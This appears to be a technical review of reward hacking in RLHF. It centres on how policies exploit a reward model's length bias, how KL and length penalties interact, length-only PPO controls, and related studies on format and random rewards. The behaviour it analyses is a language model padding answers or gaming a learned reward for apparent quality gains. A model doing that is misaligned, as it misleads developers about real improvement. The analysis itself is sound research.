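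If the reward model gives a concise 100-token answer and a padded 230-token answer the same score, no value of the KL coefficient β will raise the odds of the concise answer over the padded one above their level in the SFT model. A length penalty of α = 0.005 per token, with β = 0.04, raises those odds by a factor of about 11 million in the exact solution. But if a padded answer and a useful one have equal scores and equal lengths, neither the KL term nor the length penalty will change their relative odds.

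Ordinary training departs from this optimum. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny transformer on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted certain wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one of the 64 prompts, training cut that share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16.0%, though results varied widely between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose sharply in every run. This happened because all the prompts share one set of weights, so when a shortcut is rewarded on most prompts, the updates from those prompts reinforce each other. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores on nearly every prompt resembles the second case, but nobody has tested whether the analogy holds for length.

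Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a learned reward in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment of each summary's "true" quality, and they trained a small reward model on the larger model's choices. They used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

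With a KL coefficient β of 0.001, the true reward collapsed. At β = 0.01, it peaked when the KL divergence reached about 100 and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. A divergence of 100 subtracts a full point from the reward at that β, but the divergence still rose past it. By the end, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 21% of the time, only slightly more often than the SFT model's 16%.

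Their own method keeps the same β and changes which answers training reinforces. For each answer, it computes the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would turn an above-average score into a below-average one, or the reverse. Answers whose scores flip easily get less weight, or even a weight of the opposite sign. This raised the win rate from 21% to 60%. At every distance from the SFT model, the small reward model also agreed with the larger one more often than under the plain algorithm. Two models can therefore have the same KL divergence from the SFT model and differ greatly in quality. The experiments were not about length, but a model could exploit a reward model's length bias in the same way.

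### When no β is large enough

A KL term can contain errors in the reward only if very large errors are rare enough. In the exact solution, each answer's weight is its SFT probability times exp(R/β). If the probability of large overestimates falls fast enough, some β keeps the total weight finite. If overestimates are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential, exp(R/β) grows faster than that probability falls at every β, and the solution puts its weight on ever more overrated answers.

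Suppose the reward model overrates answers by more than r with probability 1/r² under the SFT model. A model that shifts 1% of its probability to answers overrated by more than 1,000 raises its average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Shifting the same 1% to answers overrated by more than a million raises the average by at least 10,000 points, with a divergence of only 0.22. No practical β would make the KL penalty outweigh that gain, even if the answers are no better than before.

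With an exponential tail, where the probability that an answer is overrated by more than r is exp(−r), shifting 1% of the policy's probability to answers overrated by more than 1,000 gains the same 10 points but produces a divergence of about 10. Any β comfortably above 1 then makes the KL penalty larger than the gain.

Errors from length are milder than heavy-tailed errors because a generation cap limits how long an answer can be, and the reward model's preference for length often levels off. But β may still have to be very large to control them. Suppose the SFT model stops with probability 1/100 at each token, and the reward rises by 0.0054 per token without levelling off. In the exact solution, each further token multiplies an answer's probability by 0.99 · exp(0.0054/β). When β is below 0.54, that factor is above 1, so longer answers are more likely than shorter ones and only the cap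 limits their length. The average length would be about 215 tokens at β = 1 and about 122 at β = 3.

By the same calculation, the minimum β is 1.8 for RLCD and 2.6 for Stack. All three minimums are far above 0.12, and Singhal and colleagues had trouble getting runs to converge with β above that value. Their WebGPT run with β = 0.12 probably stayed at 120 tokens because it stopped after 150 to 200 steps, well before reaching the exact solution, and because its wording had drifted enough for the KL term to act as a penalty on every token.

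### Using both terms

In practice, developers usually keep the KL term and add a length penalty to it. In *ODIN*, the reward that PPO maximises is

R(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] − α · len(y)

Because the length penalty corrects only one known bias, the KL term is still needed to guard against others that nobody has identified. With a length penalty alone, a model could still repeat phrases, refuse too often or drift into odd wording that happens to score well. Even when the reward was length alone, PPO gave better answers with a KL term than without one. Ono and colleagues found that their method also failed at β = 0.001 and worked only with a stronger KL term.

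A length penalty also reduces the β a run needs. With α = 0.005 in the example above, each token adds only 0.0004 of net reward, and the minimum β falls from 0.54 to 0.04. In the exact solution, holding the average at 125 tokens requires a β of 2.7 without the penalty and 0.2 with it. A smaller β leaves the model freer to improve in ways unrelated to length.

The length and KL penalties add up, so a developer who tunes them separately can penalize length too heavily. On WebGPT, an α of 0.005 is just below the break-even penalty of 0.0054 per token, and a 5% drift in wording at β = 0.04 adds another 0.002. Neither alone would make the short answer score higher, but their total of 0.007 would. An α taken from the slope of reward against length should therefore be a little lower when β is large or the model has drifted far.

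Setting α first is simpler because the slope of the reward does not depend on β. The developer can then choose β for overall quality while logging the KL divergence per answer and per token. If the KL per answer rises while the KL per token stays flat, the answers are getting longer without diverging further from the SFT model at each token, and raising β would be an inefficient way to shorten them.

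## How does a penalised run compare with one rewarded for length alone?

A length penalty and a larger β are both meant to limit length while keeping what the policy learns from the reward model, but neither shows how much that is. To find out, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model in PPO with a reward that depends only on the number of tokens in the answer, and so carries no information about whether the answer is true, relevant or well written.

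PPO rewarded for length alone is a useful control. If it improves on the SFT model nearly as much as plain PPO does, plain PPO could have made most of its measured gain without a learned reward. A penalised run should also beat this control at the same length before anyone credits its reward model with the gain.

### A reward that counts tokens

The reward for an answer y is

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

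where L is a target length. The reward rises by 1/L per token until it reaches 1 at the target, then falls at the same rate and reaches 0 at 2L. With L = 156, an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64 and one of 230 tokens earns 0.53.

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack, though the first version of the paper, from October 2023, gives 200 for Stack. The SFT model's answers on Stack already averaged 203 tokens and the length-only model's averaged 252, so 250 fits the results better.

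On WebGPT, the target equals the length at which training cut answers off, so no training answer could exceed it. The length-only reward therefore rose by a constant 1/156, or about 0.0064, per token. Plain PPO's reward rose by about 0.0054 per added token on the same dataset, so the two incentives were similar in size.

For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained two models rewarded for length alone, one with their usual KL term and one with β = 0. As a baseline without reinforcement learning, they drew eight answers to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model according to the simulated judges, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

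| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only PPO, β = 0 | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With the KL term, length-only PPO's win rate was within two points of plain PPO's on every dataset. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so these gaps could easily be noise. On WebGPT, length-only PPO's answers were only 18 tokens longer than the SFT model's, while plain PPO's were 130 tokens longer.

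Singhal and colleagues conclude that optimising for length explains a significant share of the gains in these settings. They add that the preference labels may still be right, because answers of the right length are often more informative.

The first version of the paper also compares the length-only models directly with plain PPO, which the final version does not. Length-only PPO won 48% of these comparisons on WebGPT, 48% on RLCD and 43% on Stack. The first two results are close to ties, but on Stack the length-only model clearly lost, although both models had beaten the SFT model by almost the same margin. Training with the Stack reward model therefore produced an improvement that the comparison with the SFT model did not show. This agrees with the bucket analysis, where about half of the reward gain on Stack remained at equal length.

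### Why the longest of eight did worse

On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer answers on average than length-only PPO, but its win rates were 8 and 12 points lower, respectively. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. On Stack, all the methods produced answers close to the 256-token cap, and the 2-point gap means little.

The exact solution of the PPO objective does not predict this result. When the reward depends only on length, answers of equal length earn equal reward and so keep the same relative probabilities as under the SFT model. Picking the longest of eight answers also preserves these probabilities, because it selects only on length. At any given length, both methods should produce the same mix of good and bad answers as the SFT model. They could differ only in how they spread the extra length over prompts.

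Real PPO runs do not reach that solution. At that solution, with β = 0.04 and a target of 156 tokens, each token up to the target would multiply an answer's probability by about 1.17, so nearly all answers should be close to 156 tokens long, but the trained model averaged 118. PPO also updates weights shared across all prompts, so the model may have learned general habits that go with longer answers, such as giving a reason or a second example. The longest of eight samples from the SFT model is more often an answer in which the model happened to miss a good place to stop. This explanation is a conjecture, though Singhal and colleagues also suggest that PPO's learning dynamics may themselves help the model.

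They suspect that the KL term matters too, and the runs with β = 0, which remove it, support this. In those runs, answers grew to more than 160 tokens on WebGPT and RLCD, and the win rate on RLCD dropped from 64% to 51%. A 163-token answer on RLCD gets a length reward of 0.64, compared with 0.82 for a 98-token answer, so the run without the KL term probably did worse even on the reward it was trained on. The KL term penalises added text least when it is text to which the SFT model already gives high probability, whereas without the term, repetitive or off-topic text of the same length gets the same reward.

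However, staying close to the SFT model cannot be the whole explanation, because the longest-of-eight answers stayed close to it and still did worse. Choosing one of eight samples can raise an answer's probability at most eightfold, which limits the KL divergence from the SFT model to ln 8, or about 2.1.

### Do the judges simply prefer longer answers?

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to these results, which is that people and models such as GPT-4 may favour long answers in these settings. If so, plain PPO and length-only PPO may have tied because both produced longer answers than the SFT model and the judges scored both higher for the extra length.

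The comparisons with longer answers show that the judges did not decide on length alone. A judge that only counted tokens would have ranked the longest of eight sampled answers above length-only PPO, and the run without a KL term above both. On WebGPT, it would have preferred plain PPO's 230-token answers to the length-only model's 118-token answers almost every time, but the judges split nearly evenly.

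Judges may still reward moderate extra length while marking down text that rambles, in which case part of the 56% and 64% win rates would be bias. The bias would not need to be large. In *RSI Arena*, a 2026 study in which people asked their own questions and voted between two models' answers, the longer answer won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% of the time when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Length-only PPO's answers on WebGPT were on average 1.18 times as long as the SFT model's and won 56% of the time.

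The longer answers may have been more complete, so those votes do not show that people were wrong to prefer them. An experiment in *JudgmentBench* (2026) comes closer to separating length from quality. In its original pairs, the better answer was nearly always the longer one, and human annotators chose it 70.3% of the time. When the same annotators saw pairs rewritten so that the weaker answer was longer, they chose the better answer only 43.7% of the time. The average of the two rates is 57%, so about a third of the original 20-point advantage over chance remained once length was balanced. Rewriting an answer to a new length can also change its quality, and *JudgmentBench* warns that this comparison does not isolate length bias.

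Replacing the simulated judges with people would therefore not remove the problem. The usual remedy is a statistical adjustment, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced after the first length-only results. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the method fits a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then computes the win rate expected if the lengths were equal. The adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models, from 0.93 to 0.98.

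A comparison that uses regression to control for length would be a harder test for length-only PPO. But if nearly every answer from a model is longer than the baseline's, the regression has few pairs of equal length to fit and has to extrapolate. It also treats any value that comes with length as bias, including the value of an explanation that the reader needed.

### Penalised runs beside the control

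The penalised runs were compared with plain PPO, whereas the main length-only results are comparisons with the SFT model. Direct comparisons in the first version of the paper give both a common baseline, plain PPO. The table shows win rates against plain PPO, with average length in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Length-only PPO | 48% (118) | 43% (252) | 48% (98) |
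| Length-only PPO, β = 0 | 47% (167) | 42% (248) | 44% (163) |
| Linear length penalty | No convergence | No convergence | 44% (72) |
| Overlong answers omitted | 48% (127) | No convergence | No convergence |

On WebGPT, the run that omitted overlong answers had the same win rate as the length-only run at similar lengths. Only the first run used the learned reward, so the WebGPT reward model added nothing that the judges could detect. This may also help explain why the linear penalty failed there, since PPO has little left to learn from once a penalty cancels the length part of such a reward.

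On RLCD, the penalised run scored 4 points below the length-only run, with answers 26 tokens shorter. Linear interpolation between the SFT model and the length-only model gives a win rate of about 41% at the penalised run's length of 72 tokens. The penalised run scored 44%, which is 3 points higher. This gap is consistent with the penalty preserving some quality, but it is about the size of the noise, and win rates may not rise linearly with length.

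Comparing two models by their scores against a shared opponent is indirect and can mislead, as the Stack results show. Length-only PPO beat the SFT model 59% of the time there, but the two scored almost the same against plain PPO, at 43% and 42%. The RLCD figures could hide a similar gap between the penalised and length-only models, in either direction. They do show that these judges had no large preference for the penalised run over plain PPO.

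### Stronger reward models and other trivial rewards

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites the length-only result as the clearest precedent for an apparent gain in quality that is mostly due to length, and notes that the evidence comes entirely from chat. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the length-only PPO experiment with a current reward model for comparison, but several are similar enough to suggest what it would find.

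In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base using PPO with β = 0, no length penalty, and the same Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used. They also trained a model on mathematics problems with a checker that gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. That reward contains no information about how to hold a conversation, so for chat it can serve as the length-only control.

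| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics prompts, checker | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The checker alone produced 71% of the reward model's gain on Arena-Hard and 45% of its gain on the length-controlled test. Yin and colleagues started from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, so some of this gain may be the model learning to give an orderly answer at all. The reward model still had a large lead, which held up when they adjusted Arena-Hard for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8) and when they changed the judge to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model wrote longer answers, but a model evidently learns much more than length from a current reward model.

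Li and colleagues' results with a multiplicative penalty support the same conclusion, because their 8-billion-parameter model improved with almost no change in length, which a length-only reward cannot explain. Weng and colleagues compared their length-controlled method with training on quality alone, which produced much longer answers. After they adjusted the Arena-Hard judgments for length, their method stayed close to the quality-only run and ahead of the two other length-control methods they tried.

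Formatting can also be mistaken for quality. In *RSI Arena*, list items and bold text affected people's votes more than length did. If training with a reward model has only taught the language model to write in bullet points, a matched-length comparison would not show this.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train six models on mathematics with a reward that ignores whether the answer is right. The reward gives 1 point for a correctly formatted answer, plus a length term that by default peaks at half the maximum length. Averaged over three mathematics tests, these models scored 92 to 107% as high as models rewarded for correct answers. Improvement over the untrained model is a fairer measure, and it gives a wider range, from 78% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to 123% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Much of the second figure is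 luck, since more than half of that model's lead comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024.

Most of the improvement came from rewarding format. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding format alone gave 91% of the improvement that rewarding correctness did. The share was only 59% for a Llama-based model, and adding the length term raised it to 85%. Xin and colleagues explain that the untrained Qwen model, given 64 attempts, already solved almost as many problems as the trained ones, so training mainly made it more likely to produce an answer it could already find. They expect little gain from a weak base model.

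The shape of the length term also matters. When Xin and colleagues added a reward proportional to length on top of the reward for correctness, answers grew so quickly that 52.9% hit the length cap by step 54, and accuracy fell sharply. The WebGPT run rewarded for length alone had the same kind of incentive but a far shorter cap.

Even random rewards can raise a model's test scores. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones, but Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Papers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the Qwen model had seen the test problems, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gain to changes in how varied the model's outputs are and questions whether contamination explains its own results. *Probe with Participation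 Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of one model on identical answers with identical random rewards and got different outcomes, so the gain depends at least partly on the model being trained. A length-only control from one base model is therefore weak evidence about a penalised run from another.

### What a decisive comparison would need

A direct test would start every run from the same SFT model and use the same β, number of steps and generation cap. Some runs would use the learned reward with different values of α, and each would be paired with a length-only run aiming for the same average length. Choosing the target L for each length-only run would take a small search, because the WebGPT run with a target of 156 ended at 118 tokens. Repeating each setting with several random seeds would show how much otherwise identical runs differ.

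The judges would then compare penalised and length-only answers directly, in both orders, using only pairs of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) compared two reward models this way, keeping only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 3 tokens. That left 100 to 250 pairs per setting, and one model won 58%, 57% and 52% of them. The standard error with that many pairs is 3 to 5 points, so the 52% is indistinguishable from a tie. Detecting a true win rate of 55% four times out of five takes about 780 pairs without ties. Sampling several answers per prompt from each model and pairing those closest in length would supply more pairs.

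Many papers compare average lengths, but matching lengths for each pair is stricter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), for example, reports that its GRPO model wrote shorter answers than the baseline on average and still beat it under all four judges. This is good evidence that the wins didn't come from judges favouring length, but the average doesn't show which prompts the shorter answers came from.

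The comparison takes a moderate amount of compute. Each of Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs took about 32 GPU-hours. Three values of α, a matched length-only run for each, and a plain PPO run make seven configurations. Using three seeds for each gives 21 runs, or about 670 GPU-hours, not counting the search for L. If the penalised model won at equal length, the learned reward would have improved the content in a way that rewarding length alone cannot. A tie would mean that the penalty had only set the length.
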